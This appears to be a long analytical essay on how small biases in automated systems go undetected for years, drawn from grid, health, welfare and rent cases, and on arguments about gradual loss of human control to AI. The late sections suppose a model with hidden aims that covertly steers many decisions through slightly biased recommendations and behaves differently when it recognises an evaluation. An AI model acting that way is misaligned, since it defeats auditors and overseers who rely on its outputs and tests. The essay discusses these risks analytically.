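A safety margin that absorbs a small bias can still let a slightly larger one do a surprising amount of harm. Suppose a grid keeps enough reserve to cover demand up to 9% above the forecast, and the forecast's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%. The table shows how often demand would exceed the reserve.

| How far the forecast runs low | Hours a year in which the reserve runs out | Hours due to the bias |
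|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 8 |
| 1% | 34 | 22 |
| 2% | 86 | 74 |

A bias four times as large causes about nine times as many extra hours of shortage. The bias does no damage in more than 8,600 of the year's 8,760 hours, so staff who judge the forecast by a typical day will think it is fine.

A small bias can grow when a program's output feeds back into its training data. Suppose a program estimates how long maintenance jobs take, and its estimates are always 1% longer than its training records suggest. A job that needs 100 hours gets 101. The crew uses all the time, so the records show 101 hours, and the next version of the program recommends 102. By the tenth version, the estimate is 110.5 hours.

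A test wouldn't reveal this, because crews adjust to the program's estimates and every job takes exactly as long as predicted. If crews used only half of the extra time, the estimates would settle at about 102 hours, so the outcome depends on how closely people follow the software. A utility could check by giving some crews no estimate and timing their work.

The effects of a forecasting bias accumulate in the management of Brazil's reservoirs, where each decision builds on earlier ones. Hydropower produced 57.7% of the country's electricity in 2025, and planners use forecasts of how much water the rivers will bring to decide how much to use now and how much to save. The official forecasting model is a linear statistical one, not machine learning, and its bias is not small, but a learned model with the same bias could do harm in the same way.

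Brigatto, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts*, reran the official model for every month from January 2011 to September 2024, using only the river data available at each date. They compared its forecasts with what happened and allowed for correlation between successive errors. For the Southeast, the forecasts were too high by an average of 1.28 gigawatts one month ahead and 5.39 gigawatts a year ahead. The whole country uses about 80 gigawatts. The model forecasts that river flows will return to their long-term average, based on records going back to 1931, but in recent years they have often stayed below it.

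Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026), in *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, then traced how such forecasts affect the power system. If planners expect plenty of rain, saving water seems less valuable, so the planning program uses more of it and delays starting fuel-burning power stations. The next month begins with less water in the reservoirs, but the forecast is still too optimistic, so the program again uses more than it should for the amount left.

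A simulation compared two versions of the planning program, one trained on the official forecasts and one on corrected forecasts, using the same 2,000 sequences of river flows over five years.

| Simulated result | Official forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average five-year cost of fuel-burning generation and power shortages | 208 billion reais | 29 billion reais |
| Sequences with power cuts | 10.3% | 0.9% |
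| Average electricity price, in reais per megawatt-hour | 311 | 232 |

Starting from the same reservoir level, the two versions used fairly similar amounts of water in any single month. But the gap in stored energy reached 8 gigawatt-months in September of the first year and 29, about a third of the country's monthly use, in August of the third. Yearly average prices were similar for the first two years and then began to diverge. A two-year trial that measured annual prices would have missed most of the damage.

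Rainy years can hide the bias even longer. If the rivers run high, saving less water seems to have been the right choice, and a few such years may convince everyone that the forecasts are good. The bias does the most harm in a drought, when water is most valuable and the reservoirs are already lower than they should be.

In practice, Brazil's grid operator often overrode the plan and ran extra power stations to save water, which cost consumers more than $3.8 billion during the 2021 drought. Brigatto and colleagues don't claim that the historical record proves the forecasts were to blame, because the droughts and other simplifications in the planning model also mattered. Their simulation isolates the effect of the forecasts, but it probably overstates the harm because it has no operator who steps in early. The real operator's corrections came late but prevented some of the harm.

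### Where biases come from

The formula for detecting a bias is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects who is likely to look for the bias and how to fix it.

Training data is the most ordinary source of bias. Brazil's river records were accurate, but they described a wetter past. Data from one place can also be a poor guide to another. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed a specialist in waste-sorting robots whose team found that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby. A failure that obvious gets fixed, but a model that worked almost as well at the second plant and regularly missed one type of plastic might stay in use for years.

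A model can also be trained on good data but for a badly chosen objective. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compared solar forecasts using an artificial penalty that could be set higher for promising too much power than for promising too little. One model had larger errors by the usual measure than a blend of several models but a lower penalty, so an operator who chose the forecast with the smaller error would have incurred the higher penalty. The penalty leaves out storage and other features of a real solar station, so it doesn't show what the choice would cost in practice.

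Often the objective is a business decision. Another waste-sorting specialist told Schön and colleagues that some customers want to process as much waste as possible while others want to recover more recyclable material, and that his company adjusts its system for each. If the owner chooses speed, the software will throw away more recyclable material every day.

A software supplier may profit from a bias. For example, a cloud company's assistant might recommend slightly more computing capacity than customers need. If the company tests several versions and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it may select the bias without knowing it is there. Others can benefit too. In the Brazilian simulation, a typical hydropower producer's risk-adjusted revenue was about 11% higher with the biased forecasts. Brigatto and colleagues conclude that hydropower companies have no financial incentive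 to support correcting the forecasts.

A criminal, a competitor or a hostile government could also tamper with a model or its data so that its recommendations favour them. Or a model might favour certain outcomes because training gave it an aim that its developers did not intend. This last possibility is the most speculative, and people can't tell it apart from a mistake in the data by looking at the average error.

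These last two causes also weaken the formula's assumption that the cases in a test are typical of all the cases the system handles. That assumption is usually reasonable for a bias that comes from old river records, because the records don't change when someone runs a test. If the bias is deliberate, an organisation has less reason to assume that the cases it checked are like the rest, and checking more cases of the same kind won't show whether they are.

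## Cases in which automated errors went unnoticed for years

A large enough sample can reveal a bias, but only if someone compares the system's output with the right outcome and can act on the result. In four well-documented cases, errors or alleged errors continued for years even though most of the records needed to expose them already existed. The cases concern a health-risk score in American hospitals, welfare debts in Australia, rent recommendations in American cities and the use of batteries on Britain's grid.

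None of these cases involves a language model. The health-risk score and the rent software used trained models, while a simple rule produced the Australian debts. In Britain, control-room staff using outdated software passed over the batteries. The cases show how repeated errors can go unnoticed, but not how often modern AI makes them.

### A health score that measured spending

Many American health systems offer extra nurses and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used program at a large academic hospital. The program gave every patient a risk score each year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their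 other patients who were above the 55th.

The program underestimated the needs of Black patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Of the patients selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

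The bias arose because the program predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sicker people usually have higher ones. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons include poverty, poor access to transport and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. The developer left race out of the inputs, but that could not fix the bias.

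An ordinary accuracy check would have found almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. They also used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

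| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who judged these models by how well they predicted costs would choose the first. The Society of Actuaries used that measure to evaluate the ten most widely used programs, including this one.

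The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program reached 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan slides about the study, and all such programs together reached about 200 million, according to industry estimates. The hospital's data began in 2013 and the program was still in use nationwide in 2019, so the error probably lasted at least six years.

Doctors hardly corrected the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a low score could reflect too little past treatment.

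Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had the program's inputs, its scores and records of the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the test on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the program to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

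The original study covered only one hospital, but the manufacturer's national result removes much of that objection. Powers acknowledged to HMP Global Learning Network that the study had not directly measured harm to patients.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later tested a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict. In this case 1,024 patient records were enough, so the manufacturer didn't need millions of records to find the problem.

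### Debts based on average income

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. If the person had received more in benefits than that average allowed, the government treated the excess as a debt.

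Averaging income over a year gives the wrong result when income is irregular. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$100. She therefore appears to owe A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all, although she received what she was due.

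An expert who reported to the inquiry explained in The Conversation that stable earnings were unlikely for many recipients, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on the same benefit earned A$400 every second fortnight and didn't report it, the average would be only A$200, and the overpayment wouldn't show. But a scheme for finding debts sends no letter in such a case, so nearly all the errors that had consequences went against recipients.

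According to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report calling for a royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000.

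The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. A summary of the Royal Commission into the scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued for almost three more years. It stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

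In a statement, the Prime Minister blamed ministers for ignoring victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. The statement came from political opponents of the government that ran the scheme, but the commission's account of early criticism supports it.

Recipients could disprove a debt with their payslips and bank statements for each fortnight, but someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed records from 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt arose and, in some periods, gave no telephone number. The department also hired temporary staff who lacked the expertise to deal with enquiries.

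A clerk who corrected one debt after seeing payslips would have fixed that case but left the rule in place. The fault was visible in the method, without any statistics. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology". The inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses to establish how the government came to adopt and keep the method.

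### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. The US government sued it in 2024. According to the complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to share confidential rents and lease terms, and RealPage used the data to train and run its pricing software. The Justice Department also alleged that some of the software's features limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices. From the renters' point of view, the alleged error made rents too high, though landlords would not have considered it an error.

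In an invented example of why limits on rent cuts could matter, two landlords each have a building of 100 flats at $2,000 a month, with ten empty. If only one landlord cuts rents to $1,900, that landlord fills every flat and raises monthly income from $180,000 to $190,000. If both cut, each fills only three more flats and earns $176,700. Competition pushes both to cut, because a landlord who holds out while the other cuts loses tenants. Software that discourages both from cutting keeps each landlord's income at $180,000, and tenants pay $100 a month more than if both cut.

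The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. It referred to millions of American renters but didn't estimate how much more they paid or say when the practice began. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. High rents may also have innocent explanations, such as scarce housing or better software that detects rising demand sooner. Landlords can refuse a recommendation, although the software could accept recommended rents automatically.

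A tenant would have found it very hard to tell these explanations apart. The same software might also have recommended the rents in nearby buildings. Even buildings that didn't use RealPage would be a poor comparison, because their owners could raise rents once their rivals had done so. Researchers who studied pricing software at German petrol stations could compare markets with different numbers of adopters, but leases are less public than petrol prices. Federal investigators, unlike tenants, could demand confidential records.

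The proposed settlement places more limits on the data RealPage uses than on how it calculates rents. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. The models could still learn how rents change with the seasons, but not which competitors currently have empty flats. They could not estimate differences between areas smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

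CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that automatic acceptance would remain only for users who chose it, and that lawsuits by states and renters would continue. *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a law firm's analysis by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, says the terms may indicate what other pricing software can lawfully do. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that landlords can also fix prices with public data.

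### Britain's overlooked batteries

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Britain's electricity grid. Owners of power stations and batteries submit prices for changing how much power they supply or take, and NESO's control room accepts the changes it needs. An "offer" adds power to the grid and a "bid" removes it, for example by charging a battery. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as accepting a change when a cheaper one was available. If the control room pays a gas-fired power station £110 per megawatt-hour when the same power is available from a battery for £90, it has skipped the battery.

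The pattern disadvantaged batteries. In August 2023 a trade body complained that large batteries had faced an average skip rate of 80% between November 2022 and May 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023). The consultancy LCP Delta later examined January to July 2024 for NESO and found that the control room had skipped 81% of batteries' offers and 77% of their bids, compared with 46% and 51% for all technologies. LCP Delta said its method probably overstated these rates because it could not exclude every justified skip.

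Many skips have good reasons. A battery may be on the wrong side of an overloaded line, or may run out before the need ends. NESO also found that the operators of some batteries behind a bottleneck keep trying to sell power that the lines can't carry. Paying them to stop may be the cheapest action in one half-hour but expensive over the whole day.

NESO nevertheless accepted that skip rates were too high. Its control-room systems dated from when there were fewer, larger power stations, and more than 500 new units had joined the balancing market since April 2021. Staff couldn't instruct many small units at once, so one large gas-fired power station was much easier to use than ten batteries. Staff also lacked good information about how much energy each battery had left.

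Automation reduced this error. In December 2023 NESO introduced a platform that can send hundreds of instructions with one command, and LCP Delta found that it improved battery skip rates by 10% for offers and 17% for bids. The remaining problem was too little help from software, whereas automation bias is relying on software too much.

Modo Energy (2024), a commercial data firm, estimated that skipping batteries added £24 million to balancing costs in 2023. In the first four months of 2024, skipping them added 1.5% to the cost of the balancing market. All balancing charges make up about 3.4% of a household's electricity bill, so the skips added roughly 50 pence to a £1,000 bill. No household would have noticed that, but battery owners noticed the skips because they lost sales.

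Later figures are mixed. Skip rates for all technologies fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. For batteries, ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports a fall from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. But the battery rate in July 2026 was about 44%, the same as a year earlier, according to NESO. Far more battery power was on offer by then, so the amount skipped rose from 61 to 166 gigawatt-hours. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that batteries had offered more than twice as much power that summer as the summer before, while NESO took almost exactly the same amount.

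Nobody can use NESO's current method to calculate how long the problem lasted, because NESO did not keep some of the necessary data before December 2024.

### What delayed discovery

The people who lost money or care had very different chances of seeing what was happening.

| Case | Who bore the cost | What they could see | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Black patients | Little or nothing | Researchers linked scores to medical records |
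| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | A debt, often unexplained | Public criticism, followed by a court ruling |
| RealPage (alleged) | Renters | Their own rent and advertised rents | A federal lawsuit |
| Battery skips | Battery owners and, slightly, all customers | Their own rejected offers | A trade body's complaint about skip rates |

Battery owners were best placed to complain. They were few, they understood the market, and they had a trade body to combine their cases. They could also identify a skip by comparing prices, because the price of the cheaper action is published. They complained within nine months of the start of the period they had measured, although NESO took longer to publish its own measure. Patients passed over by the health-risk program probably never knew it had scored them, so they didn't know there was anything to complain about.

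The lack of a comparison group was the main obstacle only for RealPage. The health data already contained two groups, and the developer or a hospital could have compared how sick patients in each group were at the same score, but they measured the program against costs instead. For Robodebt, checking a few hundred randomly chosen debts against payslips would have been more than enough. If averaging had produced the wrong amount in 30% of cases, a sample of 200 would have contained about 60 wrong debts.

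The organisation running the system usually held the best data, but had less reason than outsiders to search it for errors. Higher rents benefited RealPage's customers, and Robodebt's errors increased the sums the government could demand. The manufacturer of the health-risk program, by contrast, confirmed the bias and helped correct it once somebody had pointed it out, so it seems more likely that the company hadn't thought to check for the bias than that it wanted to hide it.

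Staff who trusted the output contributed to the delay, but the evidence for this is uneven. It is clearest in the hospital, where doctors could check patients' records and their choices still closely followed the scores. A landlord who accepted rents automatically would not have looked at them individually. For Robodebt, the more serious failure was that people in authority heard the objections and continued anyway. Better statistical monitoring would have added little to what critics had already told them.

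There seems to be no comparably documented case yet of a language model making the same consequential error for years in a public service. This is weak reassurance, because the errors in the older cases went unnoticed for years. If an agency had started using a language model in 2024 and the model's bias took six years to surface, as the bias in the health-risk score did, the public would not learn of it until 2030.

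### Monthly figures that caught a change early

Britain's grid is also an example of quicker detection, because NESO now reports skip rates every month. The rate for offers rose from 32% in May 2026 (NESO, 2026) to 34% in June and 38% in July, while the rate for bids rose from 36% in June to 40% in July. The control room skipped 34% of batteries' bids in the week of 1 July and 55% in the week of 22 July.

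In its July report, NESO noted the increase and suggested that when prices were low or negative, staff may have committed slower power stations early and held batteries back for later, then needed the batteries less than expected. Under the reporting rules for 2025–26, NESO had to publish each month's figures by the 17th working day of the next month, so a change in early June would be public by late July.

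The skip rate for offers rose in July because the total energy NESO needed fell faster than the energy skipped, which dropped from 101 to 85 gigawatt-hours. For bids, both the skip rate and the energy skipped rose, the latter from 132 to 156 gigawatt-hours, which is better evidence of a real change.

The measure itself has had faults. NESO's *Skip Rate* (2026) records that the operator reissued all its published data twice in 2025, once to correct inconsistencies and once to fix a software bug. An investigation that used machine learning to look for causes of skips also examined the method. NESO concluded that some units had only appeared to be skipped because they were providing another service, and changed the calculation. LCP Delta has checked how NESO estimates the cost of skips, but NESO notes that the check covered only the calculation and assumed the underlying data was correct.

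## Whether accumulated reliance could end in a loss of human control

In these cases, people could still stop the errors once they understood them. A court found Robodebt unlawful, and NESO changed how its control room works after battery owners complained. Several researchers argue that growing reliance on AI could take away this ability to correct errors, through a long series of sensible decisions and without any dramatic failure.

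People can hand work to AI and still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic means of restoring it. A grid operator that lets software schedule every power station is still in control as long as its staff can recognise a bad schedule, replace the software and keep supplying power in the meantime.

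### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with the reasons why governments and markets serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are the obvious ones. A less obvious reason, which they think may matter more, is that institutions have always needed people to do the work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

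1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
3. AI will do more and more of that work better or more cheaply, and competition will push organisations to use it.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will produce those results more efficiently.
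5. Influence lost in one area is harder to keep in the others, for example when rich companies lobby for weaker laws.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

For example, a government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to pay for schools, because educated workers earn more. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

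The evidence from lawmaking bears on the third premise. The US Department of Transportation's plan to have Gemini write most of the text of its regulations, and the Emirates' plan to use AI for the whole legislative process, show that governments want AI to do work that used to require officials and lawyers. A drafter can object to a foolish instruction, and an official can refuse to carry one out. If AI replaces them, this informal check disappears, even though the minister's legal powers stay the same. The evidence from grids and trading is weaker. People still make the important decisions on the western American grid, and pension funds still invest people's money for people's benefit, even if software times their orders.

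The fourth premise is conjecture. Nobody has yet shown that a government became less responsive to its citizens because AI had replaced some of their work, and oil states may differ from other countries in ways other than their revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Electrification and computers arrived during that time, so earlier automation did not make people economically unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work.

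If they are right, the change could be hard to recognise. In the milder version of their scenario, people become richer but have a shrinking share of influence, so measures such as economic growth would look healthy throughout.

### Damage that builds up until a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with what she calls accumulative risk:

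1. AI causes many separate disruptions, none of them catastrophic.
2. Because economic, political and military systems are connected, the disruptions spread and make one another worse.
3. Each one leaves society a little less able to recover from the next.
4. A society weakened in this way can collapse after a shock that it would once have survived.

Conclusion: AI could cause an irreversible collapse even if no single AI system was capable of causing one.

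Much depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a society can survive a shock of up to 100. If disruptions reduce this limit by 5 a year and repairs restore 4, the limit falls to 50 after half a century, and a shock of 60 would cause the society to collapse. If repairs restore 5 a year, the limit stays at 100.

Brazil's reservoirs partly illustrate the third and fourth premises, because a small monthly overuse of water made power cuts much more common in simulation. But the forecasts came from an ordinary statistical model, the damage stayed within one system, and power cuts are temporary. Finance provides some support for the second premise, since many firms depend on the same few cloud providers. It remains conjecture that damage in separate sectors would outpace repairs everywhere, or that the resulting collapse would be permanent.

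Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow. She argues that a modest disturbance could trigger a catastrophe once systems are fragile, but an attack on that scale would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A trigger like winter storm Elliott, which PJM got through without cutting off its customers, would be a better test of her idea.

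Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more connected. She gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about how quickly trouble spreads, but most economies also recovered from it. She says researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against history and controlled experiments.

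### More AI to keep up with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues put most of the weight on speed:

1. Organisations that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't.
2. AI makes operations too fast and complex for people to follow, so they need more AI to manage them.
3. Essential services grow up around AI while people lose the skills to run them, so switching it off becomes more and more expensive.

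Conclusion: effective control passes to AI systems, although nobody ever decides to hand it over.

Public comments on regulations show how the second premise could work. Suppose an agency has 20 readers who can each read 50 comments a day. A campaign uses a language model to send 100,000 differently worded letters, which would take the staff 100 working days to read, so the agency gets a language model to sort them. The campaign then has a reason to use AI to find out which wording gets a letter into the agency's summary, and the agency needs better software to keep up, even though neither side has acted unreasonably.

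Trading firms already face strong pressure to act without human approval. A market maker that waited for a person to approve every price would keep offering outdated ones and lose money to faster traders. But people can still slow trading down if the rules apply to everyone. Circuit breakers halt the whole market, and Nasdaq has an order type with a built-in delay because some investors wanted protection from faster traders.

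Competition is a weaker force in power grids and lawmaking than in trading. No rival can take over PJM's grid next week by scheduling power stations faster, and a parliament that takes ten months to pass a law isn't replaced by one that takes three. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that countries compete with one another, above all militarily, and that a force without AI could be outmatched. That is plausible for air defence but less so for rules about water pumps.

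The best support for the third premise is that organisations tend to take on more work than they could handle by hand; the evidence of lost skill is still thin. The claim that going back must keep getting harder until it becomes impossible is conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can supervise doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have some margin to spare.

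### With and without a model that has its own aims

None of these arguments depends on an AI system wanting anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and institutions could cause the drift just by following their own incentives, even if every model did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from two faster routes, in which a person deliberately releases a dangerous AI agent or automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards.

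A model with its own aim could add to the problem by deliberately steering decisions through many small recommendations. For example, government departments might ask the same model whether to automate borderline tasks. Suppose careful people would recommend automation half the time, and the model recommends it 52% of the time. By the formula for detecting a small bias, auditors would need to examine about 4,900 decisions to have a good chance of noticing, and each would look reasonable. Each extra recommendation to automate could also give the model slightly more influence over later decisions.

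For accumulated reliance to end in a loss of human control, a model would need much more than an ordinary bias. It would have to keep the same aim across separate conversations and updates, recognise which decisions served that aim, and avoid showing its preference in tests. The documented cases from trading, grids and lawmaking include no example of a model doing this.

The last requirement, behaving differently in tests, is the least far-fetched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, notes that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them than in real use.

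### The International AI Safety Report on control and automation bias

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the same report describes loss of control as a hypothetical scenario in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, and regaining control is expensive or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it is likely enough to worry about. The report says it becomes more likely if models have goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend.

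The report covers automation bias under a different heading, risks to human autonomy. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the report warns that people may rely too heavily on AI output even when it is wrong. It also cites a fall in tumour detection during colonoscopies after several months of AI assistance, which appears to be the Polish result. These findings are about individuals who check too little. The three gradual arguments depend on a further step, in which society loses the ability to check at all, and no experiment has tested that step.

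The report recommends "defence-in-depth" for managing risk in general, which means using several independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. But it cautions that this approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may be less effective against risks that affect society as a whole. One possible reason is that the safeguards stop being independent. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten together miss one in a thousand, but if all three rely on the same model, they could miss nearly one in ten.

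### Resistance and backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. Writing about Kasirzadeh and about Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that they let technology drive events and treat people almost as onlookers. In both accounts, he says, feedback only ever makes things worse: each loss of human influence leads to more losses, and nothing pushes back. He describes several things that could:

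- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A bank can fail because its customers think it will, and fear of AI could change how governments use it before the feared harm occurs.
- People who lose work can organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI.
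- Countries have different institutions. The European Union may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses, and China's government can restrict AI directly, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.
- People who feel that something threatens their freedom often resist it, which psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which such reactions are strong enough to redirect AI development. Predictions of disempowerment might then prevent it from happening.

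This is a convincing case against a smooth and uniform decline, but the claim about feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's model allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They answer that the same connections can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

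People also have to notice a problem before they can resist it. The Luddites could see the looms, but nobody is likely to protest against a trading cost of 0.01%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem for armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Even when people notice, protest can take years to work, as it did with Robodebt.

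Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that early technical choices can be hard to reverse, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may organise to defend it. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that societies have escaped past technological traps doesn't guarantee that they will escape this one. His critique makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't make the future look much safer, because he offers no way of estimating whether resistance would come in time and some of the futures he describes involve revolution or war.

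### The comparison with electricity and software

Dependence on a technology doesn't by itself amount to a loss of human control. Modern societies can't function without electricity, yet nobody would say that they have lost control to it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid more narrowly, saying that AI could also become something people can't switch off without immense harm.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know what to calculate. This reply is convincing for electricity, which makes no decisions, but less so for software, which has been making them for decades. Robodebt's software made decisions, for example, but the government could have read the averaging rule and dropped it at any time, so the failure lay in how the government used its control.

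A large learned model is harder to understand than that rule. If officials also relied on AI to tell them whether the model was working, they would have little independent reason to drop it. Most AI on the grid today is far from this point, since a demand forecaster's errors are easy to check.

### Whether competition and backups would correct the drift

Rival suppliers and backup systems can correct a fault if customers can see it and the alternatives don't have it too. But leading language models often make the same mistakes as each other.

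Competition can also encourage growing reliance on AI. A bank that keeps enough staff to work without its software has higher costs than its rivals, and it benefits from the extra staff only when the software fails. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't.

Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every bank to keep enough reviewers, much as they require banks to hold capital. They could also limit how much a program may change at once, since in RAND's simulation, operators restricted to small steps steadied the grid. Competition could therefore strengthen or weaken human control depending on the rules, but someone would have to want rules that protect it and be able to enforce them.

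### The cost of refusing useful AI

Avoiding AI can also cause harm. A utility that takes longer to find a fallen power line may let a fire start, and NESO's control room passed over cheaper batteries partly because it had too little automation. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software.

Suppose a fault-finding tool saves ten lives a year but adds a small yearly chance of an uncontrollable failure that would kill 100,000 people. If we count only lives, the tool is worth using when that chance is below 1 in 10,000. People who worry about gradual loss of control and people who worry about delaying useful tools could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the tool, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

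Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable. They add that the more valuable it is, the harder people will try to get around the limits, and that countries that hold back may end up with less power than those that don't. For these reasons they regard limits mainly as stopgaps. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors.

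Most organisations can use AI without depending on it entirely. A utility can use an AI tool to find faults and still pay engineers who can find faults without it, even if their salaries look wasteful in most years.

### Observations that would favour one side

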